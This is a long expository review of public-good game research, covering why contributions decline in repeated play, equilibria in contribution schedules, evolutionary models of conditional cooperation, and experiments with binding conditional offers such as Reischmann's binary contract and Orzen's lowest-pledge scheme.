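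### Why contributions decline when people repeat the game

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used people's schedules to explain why contributions in repeated public-good games usually start fairly high and then decline. In their experiment, 140 students in Zurich filled in the standard contribution schedule and also played ten rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens and λ = 0.4. The groups changed at random after every round, so participants had little chance to build a reputation. In each round, participants also stated how much they expected the other three to contribute on average, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

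Of these students, 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Their average schedule was close to a straight line with α = 0.956 and β = 0.425, which has a fixed point of only 1.7 tokens. Over the ten rounds, their average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 each round.

They did not fall straight to 1.7, partly because they changed their expectations slowly. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that

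new belief = 0.415 · (others' last average) + 0.569 · (previous belief) + 0.118.

A person who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would expect about 8.3 in the next round. Participants also matched their beliefs more closely than their schedules implied. Their contributions rose by 0.67 tokens for each extra token they expected from the others, and by a further 0.24 for each extra token their schedules prescribed. One possible reason is that some people gave more to encourage others, even though the groups kept changing. In later rounds, schedules had more influence and beliefs less.

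To find out what caused the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with the real first-round choices and the real groupings, and varied how the simulated players behaved:

| How players contribute | How they form beliefs | What happens to contributions |
|---|---|---|
| **Match their beliefs exactly** | Expect the others' last average | Stay at 8 |
| **Match their beliefs exactly** | As estimated | Stay near 8 |
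| **Use their own schedules** | Expect the others' last average | Fall faster than they really did |
| **Use their own schedules** | As estimated | Closely follow the real decline |
| **All use the average schedule** | Either way | Fall similarly, but level off near the end |

Giving therefore falls mainly because people match only part of what they expect others to give, not because they are pessimistic. They lower their expectations because they see others give less.

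On these estimates, someone with the average schedule contributes about 0.77 times her belief, less a quarter of a token. If everyone is like her and starts out expecting 10 tokens, a rough calculation shows contributions falling from 7.4 in the first round to about 2.5 in the tenth. If everyone instead matched her belief exactly and started at 8, the same calculation gives contributions of about 7.9 in the tenth round.

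Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders speed up the decline but are not necessary for it. The simulation with the average schedule does not quite test this, because that average includes the free riders' zeros. The 77% of participants who are not free riders have an average schedule of about 1.24 + 0.55 times the others' average, which has a fixed point of 2.8. Without free riders, contributions would still fall from the initial 8 tokens toward 2.8, so the conclusion holds.

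Self-interest is another possible explanation when the same people stay together. *Cooperation over finite horizons* (Ambrus and Pathak, 2006) proposes that selfish players contribute early because this leads conditional cooperators to give more in later rounds. This incentive weakens as the end approaches. In the paper's experiments, selfish players stopped contributing between rounds 5 and 6 on average, and conditional cooperators between rounds 7 and 8. The theory requires that conditional cooperators never raise their contributions by more than one token when the others give one token more. Without this limit, a group could have several equilibria, some with optimistic expectations and some with pessimistic ones.

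### Equilibria in real schedules

In *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?* (2017), Wolff directly calculated which contributions are consistent with everyone's schedule, instead of relying on the slower process of learning over ten rounds. He treated each person's schedule as her list of best replies and looked for combinations of contributions in which everyone gives the amount her schedule lists for the others' contributions. He calls these combinations revealed-preference Nash equilibria, and they are the fixed points of the schedules.

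Wolff's participants in Konstanz had all taken part in earlier public-good experiments, which should have reduced confusion. They could choose from only six contribution levels, so people in groups of three could respond to each combination of the other two contributions instead of only to the average. Wolff then hypothetically matched every participant with every possible partner or pair of partners from the same version of the game.

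| | Groups of three, λ = 0.5 | Pairs, λ = 0.75 | Pairs, λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 236 | 76 | 82 |
| **Nobody contributes in the only equilibrium** | 60.1% | 29.8% | 38.1% |
| **Somebody contributes in the only equilibrium** | 2.1% | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| **Several equilibria** | 37.7% | 57.0% | 31.3% |
| **No equilibrium** | 0.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

Many of the groups with several equilibria could settle on contributing either nothing or most of their endowment. In 21.4% of all groups of three, one equilibrium had no contributions and another had average contributions of at least 80% of the endowment. The same was true of 38.1% of pairs when λ was 0.75 and 17.4% when it was 0.67.

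The share of groups with at least one free rider is close to the share that can sustain only zero. Wolff classified 16% of participants as free riders in the pairs with λ = 0.75 and 21% in the pairs with λ = 0.67. If partners meet at random, 29% and 38% of these pairs include at least one free rider, almost exactly the shares in the table. In groups of three, 23% were free riders, so 54% of groups include at least one, compared with the 60% that can sustain only zero. The match is partly luck, because pairs without a free rider can also end at zero, for example when each person gives half of what the other gives. But it suggests that one free rider usually decides the outcome in groups this small.

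Wolff found several equilibria in 37.7% of groups, more than Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion predicts. By Fehr and Schmidt's estimate of how preferences vary, only 40% of people dislike earning more than others strongly enough to match their contributions in the three-player game. All three members must be of this kind to sustain contributions, which happens in 0.4³ = 6.4% of groups.

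In the working-paper version, *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, Wolff distinguishes two situations that groups in the same experiment may face. Groups whose schedules allow only zero contributions face a social dilemma, while those whose schedules allow both low and high contributions face a coordination problem, as in the weakest-link game. Group members can't tell which situation they are in unless they know one another's schedules, and participants normally don't.

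### Which equilibrium people choose

Despite this lack of information, the equilibria predict one-shot behaviour fairly well. *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"* (Wolff, 2025) used the schedules from the earlier study to predict how often other people would choose each level of contribution. When two schedules allowed several equilibria, Wolff assumed people would play the one with the highest total payoff. Across eight data sets, six of them from other researchers, his predictions missed the actual share of people choosing each level by about 13 percentage points. Predicting that nobody contributes missed by about 30 points, and Fehr and Schmidt's model by 22. A model by Jasmina Arifovic and John Ledyard did about as well as Wolff's in groups of three, but worse in pairs.

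A population's behaviour is easier to predict than one person's. In a further experiment, 152 participants played once in pairs, with 15 euros each and λ = 0.67. Before choosing, each saw the schedule her partner had filled in earlier in the session. The equilibrium with the highest total payoff correctly predicted 51% of the participants' choices. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time, but predicting zero for everyone was right 41% of the time, so the schedules improved on this by only ten percentage points.

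About a third of these participants were in pairs with several equilibria, and their choices show what selects among them:

| Choice | Share of the 50 participants |
|---|---|
| **Equilibrium with the highest total payoff** | 36% |
| **Equilibrium with the lowest or the average contributions** | 26% |
| **Another equilibrium** | 2% |
| **No equilibrium** | 36% |

The best equilibrium was the most common choice, but only about a third of people picked it. Among the 16 who gave stable answers and believed that other participants' answers were stable too, 44% picked it and only 19% chose a contribution outside any equilibrium. The samples are small, but Wolff points to a similar result in Van Huyck and colleagues' 1990 weakest-link experiment, where 31% of first-round choices fitted the best equilibrium.

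This is a reason for caution about the theory of binding reaction functions, in which each player judges a set of rules by the fixed point she likes best. Without a contract to choose a fixed point for them, people do not reliably act as if they will reach the one they prefer, even after seeing the other person's schedule. Wolff suggests that groups could solve many public-good problems if they agreed beforehand on how to choose among equilibria. His experiment did not test this, because participants had no chance to make such an agreement.

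### Rules that evolve from free riding

Gudmundsson and Hougaard use a simulation, rather than real schedules, to ask which rules would survive if successful ones spread. The game is the standard one with four players, 20 tokens and λ = 0.4. A rule sets a contribution from 0 to 20 for each possible total by the other three players, from 0 to 60, and the contribution never falls as that total rises.

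Each run starts with 500 rules, all pure free riding. In each game, the program draws four rules at random, finds their highest fixed point and pays the players accordingly. After each batch of 10,000 games, in which each rule plays about 80 times, it replaces the worst performers with altered copies of the best. A copy may contribute one token more or one token less than the original at any given total. The program makes fewer and smaller changes as the run goes on, and stops after 15,000 batches. Gudmundsson and Hougaard carried out 100 such runs, or 15 billion games.

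The surviving rules resemble the one recommended on theoretical grounds, which is to match the average and round down. The median contribution among the 50,000 final rules equals the rounded-down average at almost every high total, with an exception at 59. The results are noisier for totals below about 45, because groups seldom invested so little in the later batches. Poor responses to low totals therefore rarely reduced a rule's payoff, so selection did little to remove them.

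The program always selects the highest fixed point, which helps cooperation get started. A rule can differ from free riding only in that it contributes 1 when the others contribute 3 or more in total. Against three free riders, this rule contributes nothing and earns 20, as they do. When four copies of it play together, everyone contributing 0 and everyone contributing 1 are both fixed points. The program selects 1, so each copy earns 20.6, compared with 20 if all contributed nothing.

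If the program picked the lowest fixed point instead, the four copies would stay at 0 and have no advantage. For cooperation to start, some rule would have to contribute when the others contributed nothing, and it would lose 0.6 for every token it gave. The simulation shows which rules do well once a contract picks the best outcome for its users, but not that cooperation would evolve without such a contract.

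The simulation also can't show whether it is better to match the average or the minimum, because every rule in it responds only to the others' total, so none matches the minimum. Another weakness is that the final rules are never tested against a pure free rider. Late in a run, each new rule is a slightly altered copy of a successful one, so a pure free rider can't suddenly reappear.

### Revising intentions before a single game

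A group can also reach a fixed point by talking. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation*, players announce whether they intend to cooperate and revise their intentions one at a time before playing the game once. Each player has a threshold k and intends to cooperate if at least k of the others currently intend to. In a group of n, a player with a threshold of 0 always cooperates, and one with a threshold of n always defects because she has only n − 1 partners.

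The order in which people speak can decide the outcome. Suppose X and Y have thresholds of 1 and Z has a threshold of 2, and that at first Y and Z intend to cooperate but X does not. If X speaks before Z, she sees two cooperators and joins them, and all three cooperate. If Z speaks before X, he sees only Y cooperating and withdraws. If Y speaks next, she withdraws too and nobody cooperates. If X speaks next instead, she joins Y, and Z then comes back. When the order is random, all three end up cooperating with probability 3/4.

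In pairs, the only thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, which correspond to cooperating unconditionally, matching and defecting unconditionally. Ohtsuki supposes that people meet at random in a large population and that strategies with higher payoffs spread. If each person initially intends to cooperate with probability p, between 0 and 1, no strategy wins for good:

- Matchers can invade a population of defectors, because defectors never exploit them and two matchers sometimes cooperate.
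- Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of matchers, because two matchers sometimes fail to cooperate, while a cooperator and a matcher never fail.
- Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, because they exploit them.

The shares of the three strategies circle around a balance point. In a pair with λ = 0.75, for example, one-third of the population at the balance point are matchers, whatever p is. The other two-thirds are cooperators and defectors in the ratio p to 1 − p. More favourable initial intentions therefore mean more cooperators and fewer defectors at the balance point, with the same share of matchers.

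Initial intentions have a larger effect at the extremes. If everyone begins by intending to defect, two matchers never cooperate, and only an unconditional cooperator can get matchers to do so. If everyone begins by intending to cooperate, two matchers always cooperate, and matching does as well as unconditional cooperation without being open to exploitation. Ohtsuki suggests that p may be near 0 when cooperating requires an action, such as paying into a fund, and near 1 when it requires restraint, such as not felling trees.

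The two-player model is mathematically equivalent to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and tit-for-tat players, provided the game lasts a very long time and players rarely make mistakes. Negotiation acts like a series of practice rounds that don't affect the payoffs, so a matcher can withdraw its cooperation from a defector before losing anything. The probability p corresponds to the share of mistakes in which a player cooperates by accident. Such a mistake can bring two tit-for-tat players back to cooperation, much as a favourable first announcement can lead two matchers to cooperate.

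In groups of three, some strategies can settle into a lasting mixture. Which ones survive depends on the return:

| Return | Strategies that persist |
|---|---|
| **λ below 0.5** | Thresholds of 1 and 2, and defectors |
| **λ somewhat above 0.5** | Threshold of 1, and defectors |
| **Higher λ** | Unconditional cooperators, threshold of 1, and defectors |

The boundary between the last two rows depends on p. In the first row, the shares may keep cycling instead of settling. The outcome changes at 0.5 because two cooperators in a group of three then start to gain from each other's contributions even if the third defects. When defectors are common, a person with a threshold of 1 usually defects too, but she gains when she meets another person with that threshold. As people with this threshold become more common, defectors find more pairs of them to exploit, so neither strategy drives out the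 other.

This could explain why experiments find both conditional cooperators and free riders, whereas many evolutionary models predict that everyone will behave alike. The agreement is only qualitative, because Ohtsuki does not fit the model to the shares of types in any experiment. Ohtsuki's players also choose between only two actions and use only thresholds, so the model cannot produce people who match half the average.

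### When people can break their word

Ohtsuki's results depend on everyone doing what they last announced. In a pair with λ = 0.75, a player who announces cooperation to a matcher and then defects earns 0.75 instead of 0.5, and her partner loses 0.25. A player who always did this would exploit matchers as easily as she exploits unconditional cooperators, and matching would lose the protection that lets it spread among defectors.

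Ohtsuki acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption and treats the final announcements as commitments. Groups might enforce them by fining people who break their word or by excluding them from later games. In this example, any fine above 0.25 would remove the gain from lying. In other models of commitment that include such fines, people who make commitments do better when the fine is large. But somebody has to observe what each player does and collect the fine. Exclusion works only if people expect to play again, in which case the game is no longer strictly one-shot. Real negotiators may also lie about their intentions at an earlier stage to influence the others, which the model leaves out too.

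### The same players under different assumptions

The four approaches differ in what holds people to their rules, what they respond to and what determines the outcome when several are possible:

| | What holds players to their rules | What they respond to | What determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and Gächter | Only their own preferences | Beliefs based on earlier rounds | First-round contributions and beliefs |
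| Wolff | Only their own preferences | Beliefs that turn out to be correct | Assumed to be the highest total payoff |
| Gudmundsson and Hougaard | A binding contract | The others' actual investments | The program picks the highest fixed point |
| Ohtsuki | An assumption that nobody lies | Announced intentions | First intentions and the order of revisions |

Two exact matchers would cooperate at very different levels under these assumptions. In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, they would stay near the level they initially expected. Wolff's method counts every pair of equal contributions as an equilibrium and predicts the highest pair. They would also reach the maximum under Gudmundsson and Hougaard's program. In Ohtsuki's two-action model, they would cooperate with probability p.

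These differences largely disappear for people who do not fully match the other's contribution. Ignoring rounding, two players with α = 1 and β = 0.8 have a single fixed point at 5. They would end there whether they learned from experience, negotiated or left the calculation to a contract. Starting from the maximum can therefore help exact matchers a great deal, but most people in laboratory experiments do not match exactly. To help them, a contract would have to change the schedules themselves by giving people a reason to promise more than they would contribute in an ordinary one-shot game.

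## Experiments in which conditional offers are binding

Economists have tested several contracts in which each person's offer commits her only if others contribute too. Contributions usually end up well above those in ordinary public-good games. But most of these experiments repeat the game, and in two of them binding offers made little difference at first. Participants also chose from a limited set of conditional offers, not from all possible reaction functions.

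### Weakest-link games without binding offers

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on how people play a weakest-link game unaided. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes it in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates in Texas each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of her own effort. These payoffs correspond to λ = 2.

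| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

Participants could not talk to each other, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort. Their first choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72% of participants had reached an effort of 1, which was the most common choice in the tenth round of every session. Everyone then earned close to 70 cents a round, although they could have earned $1.30.

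High effort is very risky in large groups. Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. She expects to earn more from 7 than from 1 only if the probability that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With a single partner, she therefore needs to be just over 50% confident that the partner will choose 7, but with 15 others who choose independently, she needs to be more than 95% confident in each of them.

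Some participants later played in pairs with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90% of participants reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed after every round, effort showed no clear trend. Pairs therefore avoided the collapse, but people reached full effort reliably only when they could influence the same partner's later choices.

In another part of the experiment, effort cost nothing, so a player could never lose by choosing an effort of 7. In the first round, 84% chose it, and by the fifth round 96% did. When effort became costly again, 84% of participants dropped to an effort of 1 within five rounds, despite their recent experience of high effort.

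Participants in the experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues readily chose 7 when it carried no risk. The experiments did not test a binding promise to match the minimum, which would also have made a high choice safe.

### Contributing if enough others do

In *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) propose a contract for public-good games in which each person contributes either everything or nothing. Each player's offer has the form "I am willing to contribute if at least k people contribute in total". The contract selects the largest set of contributors that satisfies everyone's conditions.

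In the experiment described in Reischmann (2015), *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, participants played in groups of five and stated how many of the other four had to contribute before they would. A condition of 0 meant contributing in any case, and 5 meant never contributing.

Suppose the five conditions are 2, 2, 2, 4 and 5. The contract can find the outcome by starting with everyone contributing and removing anyone whose condition fails:

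1. The player with condition 5 never contributes, so she drops out and four remain.
2. The player with condition 4 now has only three other contributors, so she drops out too.
3. Each of the remaining three has two other contributors, which satisfies her condition, so these three contribute.

If the conditions were 3, 3, 3, 5 and 5, nobody would contribute. Three people would each contribute if three others did, but each of them has only two willing others.

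Each offer is a reaction function, and the contract selects the fixed point with the most contributors, as in Gudmundsson and Hougaard's simulation. Participants in this experiment could choose any monotone rule that depends only on how many others contribute, because the six possible conditions cover all such rules.

However, the experiment cannot show whether people prefer to match the minimum or the average. When contributions can only be 0 or 1, the minimum of the others' contributions and their average, rounded down, are both 1 only if all four others contribute. Both rules therefore amount to a condition of 4.

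### Offers that others cannot exploit

Each participant had 10 points, and λ was 0.6. Her earnings depended on her own decision and the number of contributors:

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | – | 10 |
| **1** | 6 | 16 |
| **2** | 12 | 22 |
| **3** | 18 | 28 |
| **4** | 24 | 34 |
| **5** | 30 | – |

The contract has many Nash equilibria in the players' offers. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, proves that an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when nobody is worse off than if no one contributed. Here that rules out only a lone contributor, who would earn 6 instead of 10. Equilibrium alone is therefore little help in predicting how many people will contribute.

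Reischmann narrows the prediction by considering how people might revise their offers from round to round. An offer is exploitable if the other players could change theirs in a way that forces the player who made it to contribute and leaves her worse off than she is now.

Suppose the conditions are 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. Three people contribute and earn 18 each, while the other two earn 28 each. If one of those two switches to a condition of 3, her offer is exploitable, because she might become one of four contributors and earn only 24. If she switches to 4, her offer is unexploitable, because she will contribute only when everyone does, and then she earns 30. Her switch to 4 changes nothing by itself, because the other non-contributor still refuses, but if both switch to 4, all five contribute and earn 30 each.

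The efficiency theorem assumes that players switch only to unexploitable offers that leave them at least as well off, given the others' latest offers. The stable outcomes are then exactly the Pareto-efficient ones that are better than nobody contributing. In the experiment, these are the outcomes in which four or five people contribute.

"Efficient" here means Pareto efficient, so an efficient outcome need not have the highest total earnings. If four people have a condition of 3 and the fifth never contributes, the four earn 24 each and the fifth earns 34, for a total of 130. Full contribution would raise the total to 150, but the fifth person would earn 4 less, so both outcomes are Pareto efficient. If one of the four raised her condition to 4 to insist that everyone contribute, no one would contribute, and her earnings would fall from 24 to 10.

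If everyone sets a condition of 4, this deters free riding as minimum-matching does, because a single refusal leaves everyone with only 10. With a condition of 3, four people can go ahead without the fifth, but they lose the threat against her.

### How groups used the binary contract

The experiment had 195 participants in Heidelberg. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so the game was repeated, but each offer applied to only one round. Some groups used the contract, while others made ordinary voluntary contributions of 0 or 10. In the complete-information condition, everyone had λ = 0.6 and knew it. In the incomplete-information condition, each participant had a 20% chance of getting no return from the project and knew only her own return.

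Under complete information, contributions in the early rounds were similar with and without the contract. They then rose with the contract and declined without it. Over the last ten rounds, participants contributed 93% of the time with the contract and 60% without it. Over all 20 rounds, 92% of the outcomes under the contract were Pareto efficient, including all of those in the last four rounds. Only eight groups used the contract in this condition, but the difference in the last ten rounds was still highly significant.

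Incomplete information is a harder test. Each member had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project, so about two-thirds of groups of five should contain at least one such person. These people almost never contributed. If all the others had matched the minimum, or the average rounded down, contributions in such groups would have been zero. Yet in rounds 10 to 19, counting only the members who stood to gain, groups with such a person did as well under the contract as other groups with incomplete information. This was possible because participants could set a condition below 4 and so leave out those who would never contribute.

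With the contract, 81% of participants who gained from the project contributed over the last ten rounds, compared with 53% without it. About three-quarters of outcomes were Pareto efficient. In the final rounds, however, some people tried to free-ride and contributions in their groups collapsed. Reischmann attributes this partly to mistakes and partly to groups reaching efficient outcomes without the offers needed to sustain them. If a group's conditions are only just met, one defection can cancel everyone else's contribution.

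The theorem predicts outcomes better than it predicts individual choices. Of the 20 groups that used the contract, 14 settled on one outcome by the end, and all 14 outcomes were efficient, as the theorem predicts. More than 90% of the offers left the participant at least as well off given the others' previous offers. But only 41% of offers under complete information, and 53% under incomplete information, were also unexploitable, as the theory requires.

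### Offering different amounts at different totals

In most public-good games, people can contribute part of their endowment. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the contract to these games. Each player makes two offers of the form "I am willing to contribute x units if the total reaches y".

An example shows why two offers are useful. Suppose three players have 10 tokens each, λ is 0.5, and each player offers to contribute 4 tokens if the total reaches 12. All three conditions hold, so each player ends with 10 − 4 + 6 = 12. They would each earn 15 if they all contributed 10.

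If each player can make only one offer, a player who wants to propose the better outcome has to replace "4 if the total reaches 12" with "10 if the total reaches 30". Until the other two do the same, the existing agreement fails. Their offers add up to only 8, which does not meet their conditions, so nobody contributes and everyone earns 10. With two offers, she can keep "4 if the total reaches 12" and add "10 if the total reaches 30". Everyone then contributes 4 until all three have added the higher offer, after which everyone contributes 10.

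The main theorem, similar to the one for the binary contract, is that outcomes eventually become Pareto efficient if players choose unexploitable offers that leave them no worse off. In the laboratory, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient when participants had complete information, and contributions were significantly higher than under voluntary contribution. When participants had incomplete information, contributions under the contract were fairly high and did not decline, but voluntary contributions were equally high, which Oechssler and colleagues call surprising. The more flexible contract therefore lacked the advantage that the binary contract had under incomplete information.

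In another treatment, participants could make only one offer each. In the early rounds, total contributions were lower than with two offers, but later they were similar. This fits the example, in which a single offer makes it risky to propose something better. It also suggests that groups can overcome this difficulty given enough rounds, which a one-shot game does not provide.

Because the offers depend on the total, this contract is closer to matching the average than to matching the minimum. In the example, a player with both offers gives 4 when the others give 4 each and 10 when they give 10 each. She would also give 4 if the others gave 8 and 0, since the total would still be 12. To match the average at every level, she would need many more than two offers.

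### One commitment for everybody

Another approach is to negotiate one level for everyone. In 2014 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate negotiations should aim for a uniform carbon price instead of a separate target for each country. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) explain why in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. A country that sets its own target bears the full cost of its efforts but shares the benefits with the rest of the world. If it argues for a higher common price, the others will have to pay more too, so it has reason to support the price it would like the whole world to adopt.

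Schmidt and Ockenfels tested this idea in Munich with 500 participants, in groups of four. Each participant first decided whether to join a negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to post and revise proposals on screen, where they could see what each proposal would pay them. The negotiation followed one of three rules:

- **Individual commitments:** each negotiator commits only to her own investment.
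- **Tailored commitments:** the negotiators must all agree on a list that sets a separate investment for each of them.
- **Common commitment:** each negotiator proposes a minimum for all of them, and the lowest proposal binds everyone who joined.

The last rule closely resembles matching the minimum. A proposal of 75 means "I will invest up to 75 if all the other negotiators do". People who stay out of the negotiation may invest any amount, and negotiators may invest more than they have to.

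The participants had different interests. For each of them, the return from the project stopped growing once total investment passed a certain level:

| Type | Endowment | λ | Return stops growing at | Gain if all four invest 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 200 | 0.4 | 340 | 45 |
| **B** | 120 | 0.4 | 340 | 45 |
| **C** | 100 | 0.8 | 300 | 165 |
| **D** | 80 | 0.6 | 300 | 105 |

If all four join, A and B want everyone to invest 85, for a total of 340, while C and D prefer 75, for a total of 300. The lowest proposal should therefore be 75. Investing 75 each also maximises the group's total earnings, because each unit beyond 300 returns only 0.8 to A and B together and nothing to C and D.

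The common rule does well with these numbers because the people who want the lowest minimum happen to want the efficient one. If D's λ were 0.2 and each of the four invested a unit, she would get back only 0.8 for the 1 she put in. So if she joined, she would propose zero, and no one would have to invest anything.

Each participant also has a strong reason to stay out. For example, A earns 245 if all four invest 75, but 296 if she stays out and the other three commit to 80 each, the most that C and D can invest.

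The results below are from the main experiment, in which a computer enforced the commitments. Commitments and investments are percentages of the efficient level, averaged over everyone, including those who stayed out.

| | Individual | Tailored | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joined the negotiation** | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| **Commitment** | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| **Investment** | 45% | 48% | 83% |

The common rule did not deter people from joining, even though they could gain by staying out. When all four joined, they committed to 96% of the efficient level. Negotiators with individual commitments promised only 48%. Those who had to agree on a tailored list reached 87% when they succeeded, but only 43% of these negotiations ended in agreement. Many lists are efficient, but each divides the gains differently, and a negotiator can hold out for one that commits her to less.

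Schmidt and Ockenfels also ran the experiment with four identical participants. Investment was then 57% under the common rule, 58% with tailored commitments and 41% with individual ones. They conclude that the common rule did better in the main experiment chiefly because people with different interests have no obvious tailored agreement to settle on. But most of the change came from lower investment under the common rule, which fell by 26 percentage points as the share who joined dropped from 82% to 63%. Investment with tailored commitments rose by only 10 points. The common rule thus has no clear advantage over unanimous agreement when participants are identical, and its success depends heavily on how many people join.

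In another version, nobody enforced the commitments. Investment was 52% of the efficient level under the common rule and 34% under both individual and tailored commitments. A selfish player would invest nothing in this version, so many people evidently kept their word, at least in part. Investment was still higher with enforcement, by 31 percentage points under the common rule, 11 under individual commitments and 14 under tailored ones.

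Each participant played five rounds in groups that changed at random, and the computer picked one round for payment. This is close to a one-shot game because participants could not build a reputation with particular people. Investments fell slightly over the five rounds, at a similar rate under all three rules, so the common rule must already have had its advantage in the early rounds. Participants may have needed less experience because they could watch proposals change and see the resulting payoffs before anything became binding.

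Hofmann and colleagues used a more realistic setting, simulated climate conferences with student delegates at six universities in Germany and Switzerland. At each university, one committee of ten countries negotiated individual targets and another negotiated a uniform carbon price. The committees that negotiated a price achieved significantly larger emission cuts for 2050, and more countries supported their resolutions. However, the delegates were playing roles and did not pay for the cuts. They also knew that a border tax would accompany the carbon price, which may have made staying out less attractive.

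### When nobody can stay out

Orzen's "lowest common denominator" scheme is the closest test of binding minimum-matching in the standard public-good game. Four identical players had 100 tokens each, and λ was 0.5. Each stated how much she was willing to contribute, and the lowest amount stated became a compulsory minimum for all four. They then learned one another's statements and could contribute more than the minimum. The game lasted 25 rounds, with new groups in every round.

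| Average contribution | Lowest pledge binds | Voluntary contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **First round** | 45.9 | 45.2 |
| **All rounds** | 68.5 | 16.9 |
| **Last five rounds** | 95.3 | 5.5 |
| **Last round** | 100.0 | 3.2 |

All 36 participants who used the scheme contributed everything in the last round. Since nobody could expect to benefit from a reputation at that point, they had evidently learned that a high pledge was safe. But the scheme raised first-round contributions by less than one token, so people needed practice to find full contribution even though the scheme made it a weakly dominant choice from the start.

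The trend is the reverse of what van Huyck and colleagues found. In the weakest-link game, a player pays for her full effort even if someone else's is low, whereas in Orzen's game she pays only as much as the lowest pledge. The much smaller groups may also have helped, since a group of four is less likely to include someone who pledges very little.

Other groups have been less successful with a compulsory minimum. Hofmann and colleagues cite a repeated experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues (2014) in which everyone had to take part. In about 60% of the groups, the minimum rose over time and approached the best level for the group, but in the other 40% it stayed low. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people forced to take part may hold the minimum down. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Orzen's participants also had to take part.

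In Masuda, Okano and Saijo's minimum approval mechanism (2014), two players each choose a contribution and then approve or reject the other's choice. If both approve, each contributes the amount they chose; otherwise, both contribute the lower of the two amounts.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the players choose 20 and 12. If both approve, the player who chose 20 contributes 8 more tokens than her partner. If she rejects, her contribution falls to 12 and she gains 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. A selfish player will therefore reject any contribution lower than her own, and the pair will contribute the minimum. Choosing a high amount is then safe, and if both players raise the minimum by one token, each gives up 1 and receives 1.4. In the experiment, contributions averaged about 95% of the endowment. This result does not favour matching the minimum over matching the average, because with only one other player the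 two are the same.

### Promising to match at a certain rate

In experiments published in 1986, Joel Guttman used a different kind of promise. Each player first announces a matching rate, the amount she will add for each unit the others contribute directly. The players then see the rates and choose their direct contributions. Nobody matches the matching payments, so the offers are not circular and the outcome is always unique.

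If each of the other n − 1 players matches at rate m, a unit that a player contributes directly raises the total by 1 + (n − 1)m. She gains from contributing it if

λ · (1 + (n − 1)m) > 1.

In a group of four with λ = 0.4, this requires a matching rate above 0.5. For example, if the other three match at a rate of 0.6, a token from her raises the total by 2.8 and returns 1.12 to her, compared with 0.4 without matching.

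This promise is more like matching the average than the minimum, since a player's matching payment depends on the others' total direct contributions and not on who made them. But with a rate of 0.6 and three other players, the payment is 1.8 times their average contribution, and the player may also contribute directly. A matching rate also gives others a reason to contribute, and the player doesn't have to threaten to withdraw their own direct contribution.

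### How much freedom people had to choose a rule

The experiments that restrict people most tend to build in the minimum:

| Experiment | What an offer can depend on | Closest matching rule | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reischmann | How many others contribute | The minimum and the rounded-down average coincide | Same for 20 rounds |
| Oechssler and colleagues | Whether the total reaches either of two levels | The average, in two steps | Repeated play |
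| Schmidt and Ockenfels | The lowest proposal among those who join | The minimum, up to a chosen limit | New in each of 5 rounds |
| Orzen | The lowest pledge in the group | The minimum, up to a chosen limit | New in each of 25 rounds |

In the last two experiments, participants could choose how far to match the minimum, but could not choose to follow the average instead. Their high contributions therefore show that minimum-matching works when a contract imposes it, but not that people would choose it. Kurzban et al. (2001) provide some evidence on what people choose. In their real-time public-good game, most players were willing to contribute as much as the lowest contributor or slightly more. This is closer to the minimum than most one-shot schedules are, perhaps because players who can keep adjusting have less reason to contribute more than the lowest contributor.

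All of these experiments restricted the reaction functions that participants could submit. The binary contract comes closest to allowing any function, but it allows only six of the 65,536 possible rules for responding to four other people's yes-or-no decisions. A participant could not make her contribution depend on which of the others contributed. A direct test of reaction-function equilibrium would have to make all the schedules in a group binding at once, instead of only one as in the strategy method, and let participants respond to the minimum as well as the average.
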